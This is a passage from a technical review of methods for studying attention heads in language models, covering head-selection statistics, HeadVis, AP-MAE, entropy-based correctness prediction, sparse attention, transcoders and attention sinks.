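When thousands of heads are tested, some will look special by luck. If a test has a 1 per cent chance of passing a head that has no real effect, about 51 of 5,120 such heads will pass. Testing the chosen heads on new texts, as Wu and colleagues did with new needles, guards against this. Attention Tracker's rule is strict enough that the heads it keeps are very unlikely to have passed by luck, but its failure on AgentDojo shows that heads with a real effect on one kind of text may not have it on another.

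Even if the chosen heads pass a test on new texts, other heads might do just as well. A comparison with random heads from the same layers can reveal this, but one random set isn't enough because the result can depend heavily on which heads are drawn. Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to a particular part of an image and measured how far this moved the model's answer towards that part. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and none of the 12 chosen sets clearly did better than random sets from the same layers.

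In their second test, they stopped each set of heads from attending to the image and measured how much less likely the correct answer became. For two of the chosen sets, the effect was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average effect for 250 random sets. The model needed these heads to recognise the image, even though redirecting them was no more effective than redirecting random ones.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the p-value is

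$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With one random set, $p$ can't be lower than 0.5. With 20 sets it can reach 0.048, and with 250 it can reach 0.004.

Random sets can also reveal heads that the selection missed. *HeadMem* (2026), which uses retrieval heads to build a compact memory of a text, reports that disabling 16 chosen heads in Llama 3.1 8B did more damage than disabling 20 of 23 random sets. By the formula above, that gives $p = 4/24 \approx 0.17$, which is weak evidence. However, five of the random sets included a head that was critical on its own. Without that head, all five did less damage than the chosen heads.

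## How can thousands of attention heads be studied one by one?

Researchers can keep every head separate and summarise each one over a large body of text, instead of averaging heads or selecting a few. They then need scores that software can compute for thousands of heads, and a way to look closely at the few that stand out.

### From a dataset to a single link

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that Anthropic built for this purpose. Its first view is a scatter plot with one dot per head. Each axis is a score that summarises a head's attention over the whole dataset as one number. The induction score, for example, covers places where a text repeats a token, as in A B … A, and is the average attention weight from the second A to the B that followed the first. Other scores measure attention to the previous token or how widely the head spreads its attention.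 Heads with extreme scores often do something that people can recognise.

For a chosen head, the tool shows example texts and where each token attends. The published code, Anthropic's *headvis*, samples texts from ten bands, ranging from the head's strongest attention to its weakest. The strongest examples alone may show only one of the head's functions. The code stores only the larger weights, to keep files small, and ignores the first token when it looks for a head's largest weight. That token is often an attention sink. Its own row also always contains a weight of 1, because it can attend only to itself.

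Another view uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head copies the longest vectors, $a_{ij}W_O v_j$ in the notation above, and plots their queries, keys and copied vectors. Separate clusters suggest the head has several functions. Luger and colleagues use these plots only to form hypotheses, because an obvious difference in the plot may not affect the attention score.

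The most detailed view explains a single link between two tokens. It needs a trained dictionary of sparse autoencoder features, and Anthropic's has 10 million. If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and strength $z_{if}$ at position $i$, the attention score splits into pairs of features, leaving aside adjustments for token position:

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f} \sum_{g} z_{if}\, z_{jg}\, (W_Q d_f) \cdot (W_K d_g).$$

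Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, but the few largest terms may be enough to suggest why the head attended to that key position. A similar calculation with the value and output matrices shows which features the head reads and which it writes.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

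Luger and colleagues tried the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. One head performs a loose kind of induction in rhyming verse. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The largest feature pair combines an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head copies as in ordinary induction, so attending to a line break makes the model more likely to write one. Other heads of this type match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score misses all these matches because it counts only identical tokens.

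The second head, in an early layer, has three unrelated functions. Earlier work had shown that it helps the model keep track of line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also links the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the pieces of years, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The three functions form separate clusters in all the PCA plots and cover most of the example texts. Neither the examples nor the feature pairs revealed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which the team found by trying different years in a fixed prompt.

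Researchers knew that the third head attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. But none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. They included dialogues and a sentiment classification task. The PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. In the examples the team examined, when the model was about to mention something, the head attended to the place where that thing had appeared and copied it.

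The features involved were different each time. However, the head's key matrix maps the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though the features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. The team's best guess is that the head has one general job, but they are not fully convinced because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

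The fourth head attends to the item that does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20 per cent of the time.

The query and key matrices produce this preference. The team measured the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. In the residual stream, the vectors for countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head's matrices turned these vectors into queries and keys, the average was −0.47 for countries and their own cities, and 0.01 for countries and cities elsewhere.

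This head is much harder to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the team replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. These results support the explanation, but some of the head's other examples have no odd one out or aren't about places.

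### What a narrow task leaves out

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The line-length head also did other jobs, and the answer-selection head's job was broader than selecting answers. Luger and colleagues base "rarely" on earlier work and a few hand-picked heads, not on a measured rate. Still, these cases show why researchers should not rely on a head's name when deciding how to summarise it. An average over a dataset mixes a head's jobs according to how often each occurs, so the line-length head would probably have different averages on poetry and on history books.

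Ablation has the same problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* points out that removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them, so ablation shows that the head is important but not what it does.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes an attention head in Qwen2.5 7B that could easily be mislabelled as a time-arithmetic head. Removing five chosen heads, of which this was the leading one, damaged answers to clock-time sums far more than answers to other questions. Restoring the leading head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

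Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying from another subtraction prompt raised it even more, by 1.34, so the head had carried over general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. Quirke tested heads this way in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none cleanly transferred an operation. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the control experiments don't prove that the test would detect every kind of transferable instruction.

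An attention head can do several jobs that later layers can tell apart, because its output is a vector and it can write in a different direction for each job. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Researchers call this sharing of components superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention functions can also be spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

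### Attention patterns as images

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* replaces human inspection with an image model. Its method, AP-MAE (attention pattern masked autoencoder), treats each head's attention weights on a text as a greyscale picture. Each text has 256 tokens, so each picture has 256 × 256 pixels. The software takes the logarithm of each weight, because attention sinks would otherwise dominate the picture, and divides the picture into squares of 32 × 32 pixels. It hides half of the squares and trains a network to fill them in. The network's encoder then reduces any pattern to 512 numbers.

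Katzy and colleagues, who developed the method, trained it on 72 million attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. They recorded the patterns while the models correctly filled gaps in code. Training took under 100 GPU-hours. A network trained on patterns from one model could rebuild patterns from the others with moderately higher error. This is possible because attention patterns have the same shape in every model, unlike activations, whose length and directions vary between models.

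To find recurring patterns, the team ran each model on 110,000 Java inputs covering eleven tasks and sorted each head's patterns into clusters. Some heads produced few kinds of pattern and others many. Variety was greater in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one, but the largest had fewer highly varied heads than the middle one. The review cited above suggests that heads take on more functions as models grow. These results don't show a steady trend, but they measure the variety of patterns rather than functions, and one function can produce several patterns.

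The clusters also give a compact record of a prediction, with one label per head, or 720 labels for the smallest model and 1,920 for the largest. A classifier used these labels to judge whether StarCoder2's next token was correct. Its accuracy ranged from 55 to 70 per cent, depending on the task, on data where about half of the predictions were correct. It was highest for predicting where a line of code ends. For names, true-or-false values and strings, it was only 55 to 60 per cent, which is too low to be useful for flagging wrong predictions.

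The team then zeroed the outputs of heads that had most influenced the classifier. For line endings in the largest model, this gave a net gain of 271 correct answers in 2,000, which the paper reports as its headline improvement of 13.6 per cent. Half of the answers had originally been wrong, so accuracy rose from 50 to about 64 per cent. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose, so the gain in normal use would probably be smaller.

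Removing too many of these heads made every answer wrong. In the smallest model, this happened after 100 to 400 removals, depending on the task and on which heads the team removed. Accuracy fell more gradually when the team removed random heads. The role of the chosen heads is unclear, because accuracy improved whether the team removed heads linked to correct answers or heads linked to errors. Katzy and colleagues suggest that the removals settle a competition between alternative circuits, but haven't tested this.

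AP-MAE can therefore narrow down which heads to examine, but it doesn't explain them. It has only been shown to work on short pieces of Java. A text of 100,000 tokens would produce a picture with about 150,000 times as many pixels as the pictures from those short pieces.

### One entropy per head

A much simpler summary measures only how widely each head spreads its attention. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, use a variant of entropy called 2-Rényi entropy. For head $h$ at query position $i$, it is

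$$H_i^h = -\log \sum_{j \le i} \left(a_{ij}^h\right)^2.$$

The squares of the weights 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 from the earlier example sum to 0.476, which gives an entropy of 0.74. The inverse of that sum is 2.1, so the head spreads its attention about as widely as a head that attends equally to two tokens.

The method averages these entropies over the tokens of the answer to get one number per head, for example 1,024 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B. A linear classifier then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It learns a weight for each head, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero.

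Ostmeier and colleagues expect wrong answers to come with higher entropy. The sum of squares also determines how far the attention weights shift when the scores change slightly. The researchers suggest that training tends to settle the patterns a model has learned well. They present this as motivation rather than proof, because the size of a real training update also depends on other quantities.

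On questions from the dataset used for training, the entropy classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.87, and a probe on the model's hidden states did equally well. On questions from a different dataset, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.74 and the probe's to 0.62.

A plain average of the entropies over all heads, with no training, also scored 0.74. Keeping the heads separate and learning weights for them therefore raised the score by about 0.13 when the team had labelled answers from the same kind of questions, but gave no measurable improvement on other questions. The plain average also depends heavily on the model. It scored 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but only 0.54 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to guessing.

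The team also compared ways of pooling a head's entropies over tokens before training the classifier. The figures are AUROC:

| Model and dataset | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA (medical questions) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
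| Qwen3 8B, MedMCQA | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The mean was always best or tied for best. Ostmeier and colleagues describe the maximum as within roughly 0.02 of the mean, which is true in five of the six cases. The exception is Qwen3 8B on medical questions, where the maximum was 0.08 worse than the mean and the minimum was 0.22 worse.

The reported overhead is under 1 per cent of a normal run, assuming the attention weights are already available. If they are not, a modified FlashAttention could keep a running sum of $e^{2(s_{ij}-m)}$ beside the running denominator $\ell$. The entropy is then $2\log\ell$ minus the logarithm of that sum.

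### Simplifying the attention itself

Researchers can also change a model so that it has fewer attention links to study. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) add a gate to every link between two tokens. Each gate is either open or closed, and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key. They then train the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error below a set limit.

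Only 0.22 per cent of links stayed open in GPT-2, or fewer than ten per head for a 64-token text, and 0.44 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.24 to 2.29 in OLMo.

The sparse models were easier to analyse. In one copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original model. Across the tests, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer links. Tracing how features influence one another took several minutes per prompt instead of several hours. The one exception was the task of choosing a later year, for which sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original when the team ranked heads by their average importance over the whole task. The team suspects that the sparse model uses different heads for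 different examples of that task.

These findings describe the retrained, sparse model. Its answers resemble the original's, partly because the training rewards this, but it may reach them differently, so analysing it isn't enough to explain how the original works. The texts were also short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so it is unclear how many links a model would need to keep for a long document.

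Multitoken transcoders leave the model unchanged and train a second network to imitate one attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe them in a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. The network learns features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and also learns how each feature moves between tokens. It approximates the layer's combined output at position $i$ as

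$$\hat{o}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \left( \sum_h \lambda_f^h\, a_{ij}^h \right) z_{jf},$$

where $z_{jf}$ is the strength of feature $f$ at key position $j$, and $d_f$ is the direction in which it writes. The numbers $\lambda_f^h$ determine how much the feature relies on each head. This is also a way of combining heads, but each feature has its own learned mixture, and some of the weights can be negative.

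The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had interpretable attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. When the team restricted every feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features made less sense. This is indirect evidence that some functions are spread over several heads. If so, a single head is not always the right unit to study.

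The transcoder takes its attention weights from the original model, so it can show what information moves between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. Also, each feature can write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues note that this splits a function like induction, which copies many kinds of content, into many separate features.

### GPU time and reading time

| Approach | Computing | Human work |
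|---|---|---|
| HeadVis | One pass over a dataset; feature pairs also need a trained dictionary | Often a few hours to find one instructive head |
| AP-MAE | Under 100 GPU-hours of training, then a separate clustering for each head | Someone has to interpret the clusters |
| Entropy per head | Under 1 per cent extra if the weights are available | Labelled answers for the trained version; about 10,000 were enough |
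| Sparse post-training | About 14 days, on one GPU for GPT-2 and eight for OLMo | Fewer heads and links to read for each task |
| Multitoken transcoders | A new network for each layer | Up to 100,000 features per layer to interpret |

Reading time is the tighter limit for HeadVis. At one hour per head, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to study the 5,120 heads of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Ready-made scores narrow the search. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, all computed from the same public collection of texts. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts them, includes Llama 3.3 70B and can list its top eight heads for a chosen score. Researchers can use these pages without running the model again, but those who study long agent transcripts, for example, may need to recompute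 them on suitable texts. A short list can also miss heads that no existing score captures. The induction score, for example, misses rhymes.

Language models could do some of the reading. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, split a head's matrices into separate channels with singular value decomposition. For the query and key matrices, this gives

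$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_{r} \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top.$$

Channel $r$ raises the attention score when the query token's activation points along $u_r$ and the key token's along $v_r$, and $\sigma_r$ sets the channel's strength. These directions lie in the residual stream, so Cho and colleagues can label them with the automatic methods that others use for sparse autoencoder features. They can give one head several labels without choosing a task first.

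The 70-billion-parameter Llama would have up to 128 such channels per head, or about 655,000 in total, far too many for people to check. Some of the labels could also be misleading. When Quirke applied the same kind of decomposition to head activations, the strongest directions sometimes reflected a prompt's wording or format instead of the requested operation.

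## Which token positions should an attention summary keep?

Even one attention head has a weight for every pair of positions in a text. To reduce the number of weights, researchers leave out certain tokens, keep only the last token's row, or combine the weights over whole sentences. With any of these methods, they have to account for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention regardless of their content.

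### Measuring attention sinks

The sink is usually the first token, which in many models is a special start token that the software adds to every text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced a widely used measure. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and a text of $T$ tokens, they average the attention that position $k$ receives from every position that can read it:

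$$\alpha_k^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik}^{\ell,h}.$$

If this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the head has a sink at position $k$. The sink rate is the share of all heads for which this is true. With $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\left[\alpha_k^{\ell,h} > \epsilon\right].$$

Gu's team used $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. The sink rate at the first token was 77 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 92 per cent in Llama 2 7B and 99 per cent in Llama 3 8B. When they replaced real sentences with random tokens, the rate in Llama 3 8B fell only to 91 per cent, so the sink hardly depends on what the text means.

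Text length affects the average attention weight on the first token. The first position can attend only to itself and the second only to two positions, so early rows raise the average, especially in short texts. A head that always spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average weight of 0.07 over 64 tokens but 0.34 over eight, which is enough to count as a sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, reduce this problem by averaging over only the second half of the query positions. In the smallest GPT-2, on 40-token texts, the first token received an average weight of 0.563 in layers 4 to 11.

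A sink rate also depends on the threshold $\epsilon$ and is hard to interpret without it. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports sink rates of 46 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73 per cent for the 70-billion version and 78 per cent for the 405-billion version. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94 per cent for the same 8-billion model.

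The stricter figures also give a lower bound on the sink's share of attention. If 73 per cent of heads place more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token on average, that token receives at least 0.73 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, of the attention averaged over all heads and query positions. A heat map averaged this way for the 70-billion-parameter model would mostly show the sink.

Averaging the sink rate over layers can hide which layers changed. When Peng's team left out the start token, the sink rate of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93.7 to 89.4 per cent. All of the fall came from the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was about 95 per cent with or without the token. In Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 87 to 2 per cent. Records of attention should therefore state whether the software added a start token, since this can change almost every head in one model and few in another.

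### Why models learn sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend to some token. The first token is suitable because its value vector is short, so a head that gives it nearly all the attention adds little to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than those of other tokens.

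After many layers, or over a long text, attention can mix the vectors at different positions until they are too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this mixing by drawing attention to the first token. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. The activations at other positions changed much more when the start token was missing.

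One Gemma head works almost like an if-else rule. It attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

The brake account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama figures show the first effect. To test the second, Barbero's team trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks hardly appeared in models trained on 128-token texts but were common in those trained on longer ones.

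The Gemma experiment is weaker evidence than the training runs, because removing the start token can break a model that was always trained with one. In one of the team's own small models, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from this disruption.

A model seems to need a way to switch heads off, and a sink is only one way to do this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a single softmax layer needs a sink to solve a task in which it must act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. A version whose attention weights need not sum to 1 can solve it without a sink. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a gate that can shut off each head's output. The sinks disappeared, with little effect on how well the models predicted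 text.

The first token becomes an attention sink more because of its position than because of its word. When Ran-Milo and colleagues gave the first position in GPT-2 the position code of the second, its average attention weight fell from 0.563 to 0.017. Erasing the token's embedding instead left the weight at 0.561. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) created sinks by forcing a token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself, as the first token always does. In four of five models, the chosen token became a sink in 47 to 85 per cent of heads.

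### Very large activations at the sink

Sink tokens often have massive activations, which are values in a few dimensions of the residual stream that can be thousands of times larger than usual. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second layer writes these values. Later layers add only small amounts to those dimensions, so the values persist until the MLP in layer 31 of 32 cancels them by writing similar values with the opposite sign.

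The first token attends only to itself, so the attention part of a layer applies the same matrix to it in every text. This moves its vector towards a direction that the early MLP amplifies. In each of seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because these tokens attend mainly to themselves in early layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single input dimension of that MLP switches these activations on or off.

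Massive activations help create sinks through the normalisation step before each attention layer. This step divides a vector by its length. When a few enormous values make up nearly all of that length, the other dimensions shrink to almost nothing, and the normalised vector is nearly the same for every sink token. Sink tokens therefore have nearly the same key, and many heads have queries that point towards it.

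Models can also form sinks without massive activations. Sun's team trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a second normalisation step after each attention block and MLP reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate only from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. Researchers therefore cannot find every sink by looking for massive activations. Massive activations also distort averages of the residual stream over tokens.

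### What a sink can carry

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little meaning. In a language model, the causal mask limits what the first token can contribute, because its vector is the same in every text that starts with that token and cannot hold information about the rest of the text.

High attention to the start token is still a useful sign that a head contributes little. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by their average attention to this token and removed those with the highest scores. At a pruning ratio of 12.5 per cent, Gemma 3 4B's average score on eight benchmarks fell only from 0.648 to 0.641. Two standard methods for choosing what to remove lowered it to 0.594 and 0.543.

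However, at a ratio of 25 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B's average score fell from 0.673 to 0.631, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6. Sok's team also chose the heads using one of the benchmarks it later used for testing.

A sink's value vector can have an effect despite being short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it tends to point opposite to those of other tokens. After setting the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they concluded that the sink suppresses small, noisy contributions from tokens with low attention weights.

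Sinks later in a text can carry information about the text because they can attend to earlier tokens. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a head with two sinks. Tokens that attended to the same sink received similar vectors from it, so the head's outputs formed two groups, which were still visible in the residual stream of deeper layers. Deleting both sinks from the record would hide which group each token belonged to.

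Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers that attention weights alone cannot distinguish. In the first kind, the value vector is less than a fifth of the normal length, and the head adds almost nothing. In the second, the value vector has normal length, and the head broadcasts nearly the same vector to every position. Zeroing the value vectors hardly changed the model's final image representations for the first kind but did change them for the second. These models have no causal mask, so even their first token can collect information from the whole image.

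*BOS Summary* (2026) modifies a language model's start token during prefill so that it carries information about the prompt. In five combinations of model and input type, this weakened the attention sink and shifted attention to the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the sink lost only 2 percentage points of attention, but the average benchmark score was 3.6 points above the best competing method. In a model modified this way, an attention summary that ignored the start token would leave out information about the prompt.

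### Dropping the first token

To make heat maps readable, researchers often drop the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. This shows which words a head prefers, but not how much it reads from them. Consider two heads that attend to a text of three tokens:

| | Original weights | After dropping the first token | Attention to the other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.20 |
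| Head 2 | (0.99, 0.0075, 0.0025) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.01 |

The rescaled weights are identical, although head 2 takes a twentieth as much from the text. Rescaling discards the number that Sok's team used to find heads they could remove.

Rescaling does more damage when researchers average over heads afterwards. Suppose head 2 instead gives the third token more weight than the second, with weights (0.99, 0.0025, 0.0075). After rescaling, the two heads become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which average to (0.5, 0.5). Averaging the original weights and then rescaling gives (0.73, 0.27). Rescaling first gives head 2, which puts only 1% of its weight on these two tokens, as much influence as a head that puts far more there. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models combine pieces of evidence, averages before rescaling.

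Rescaling is reasonable when only the relative weights matter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, and uses attention to decide how much each token should count. It resets the weights of the first few tokens in each answer to the average and rescales the rest. The paper describes this as a fix for attention sinks, based on a manual check that found these tokens were mostly stock phrases. But the answers are part of a longer prompt, so their first tokens are not the first tokens of the text. Some of these tokens may deserve a high weight, such as a decisive "No" at the start of an answer, and resetting would remove it.

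Dropping only the first token also misses sinks at later positions. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) documents these sinks, which form when early layers change certain uninformative tokens. To find them, researchers can compute the average attention $\alpha_k$ for every position and look for unusually high values in many heads. This will also pick up important tokens, so researchers need to check the value vectors too.

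Keeping the sink's weight as a separate number for each head is safer and takes up little space. Researchers can also multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head copies, as Kobayashi's team proposed. This lowers the score of a sink with a short vector but leaves a broadcasting sink visible.

### Keeping only the last token's row

The last token's row of attention weights doesn't show what earlier positions attend to. In the final layer, the missing rows don't affect the next prediction because no later layer attends to the positions they update, but in earlier layers they can affect it a great deal.

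Suppose a prompt contains a name and ends with a question, with at least one token after the question mark. In one layer, the question mark attends to the name with a weight of 0.6. In a later layer, the last token attends to the question mark with a weight of 0.5 and to the name with only 0.01. A summary that keeps only the last token's rows would suggest that the name hardly matters, because it leaves out the 0.6. The route through the question mark has a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, though this product is only a rough guide because value and output matrices change what passes along the route.

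The row also covers only one prediction. A 200-token answer has 200 such rows, and the row used to predict the first token may differ greatly from the one used to predict a number or a name. The choice of row can change which heads a study selects, as it did for Kadir and Sonntag.

*Counting on Thinking* measures attention from the position immediately before the model chooses an action. In five layers, it sums the weights on the series of letters the model was shown as evidence. If the model writes out its reasoning first, that position comes after the reasoning. By then the model may have written a running count, and later tokens can attend to the count instead of the letters. Low attention to the letters at that point would not show that the model ignored them.

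The last row makes prompts easier to compare. Chat prompts usually end with the same tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn, so the query position plays the same role each time. But prompts differ in length, and a longer one spreads the same total attention over more keys. *Counting on Thinking* accounts for this by scaling entropy from 0, when one key receives all the attention, to 1, when all keys receive the same weight.

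### Sums, means and length

Researchers who want one number per passage can add up the weights in it or average them. The two can rank passages in opposite orders. Suppose a head reads a 2,000-token text, in which an even spread would give each token 0.0005:

| Passage | Tokens | Weight per token | Sum | Weight relative to an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.8 times |
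| Short | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 40 times |

The long passage's attention sum is twice as large, but the short passage's mean is 50 times as high. The sum is better for estimating how much of a head's mixture comes from a passage, and the mean is better for finding passages that get more of the head's attention per token. Sums tend to be larger for long passages, which was a problem in the search for reasoning-focus heads.

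Means are also biased by sentence length. If one token in a 40-token sentence has a weight of 0.2 and the others have zero, the mean is 0.005. A four-token sentence with 0.01 on each token has a mean of 0.01, although it receives only a fifth as much attention in total. Attention sinks make this bias worse, because a full stop that attracts 0.02 regardless of context raises the mean of a three-token sentence ten times as much as that of a 30-token sentence.

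Averaging over query positions adds a bias towards early text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 1,000-token text, the tenth token receives an average weight of 0.0047 from the positions that can attend to it, and the 500th receives 0.0014. The tenth token's average is higher because it includes early positions, where attention is divided among few tokens. Multiplying each row by its number of available keys before averaging corrects this, because an even spread then gives every available key a value of 1.

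### From tokens to sentences in *Thought Anchors*

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used sentence-level averages to find the steps that matter most in a model's written reasoning. They studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek R1, with 48 layers of 40 attention heads. They picked ten maths problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 reasoning traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

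For each head, the method has four steps:

1. It averages the attention weights over all pairs of tokens between two sentences. If sentence $s$ comes after sentence $t$, and they have $|s|$ and $|t|$ tokens, then $M_{st} = \frac{1}{|s||t|}\sum_{i \in s}\sum_{j \in t} a_{ij}$.
2. It gives each sentence $t$ a score $r_t$, which is the mean of $M_{st}$ over later sentences at least four sentences away. The gap keeps attention to neighbouring sentences from dominating.
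3. It computes the kurtosis of these scores, a measure of whether a few of them stand far above the rest.
4. It averages the kurtosis over the 20 traces. The team calls the heads with the highest values "receiver heads".

For $n$ sentences with mean score $\bar r$, the kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (r_t - \bar r)^2\right)^2}.$$

If one of 100 sentences scores 1 and the others score 0, the kurtosis is 98. If half score 1 and half score 0, the kurtosis is 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Multiplying all scores by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged, so this method, like dropping the sink, can rank a head that gives the sentences 1 per cent of its attention as highly as one that gives them 90 per cent.

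Some heads were consistently selective. A head's kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with its kurtosis on the other half. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their scores. The correlation was 0.45 for random heads, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Position may explain part of it. Bogdan and colleagues explain that later sentences have more preceding text to compete with for attention, which lowers their scores. Later sentences are also closer on average to the sentences that attend to them, which raises their scores. The four-sentence gap only partly corrects for this. The team reports that exploratory checks gave no sign that position invalidated its findings.

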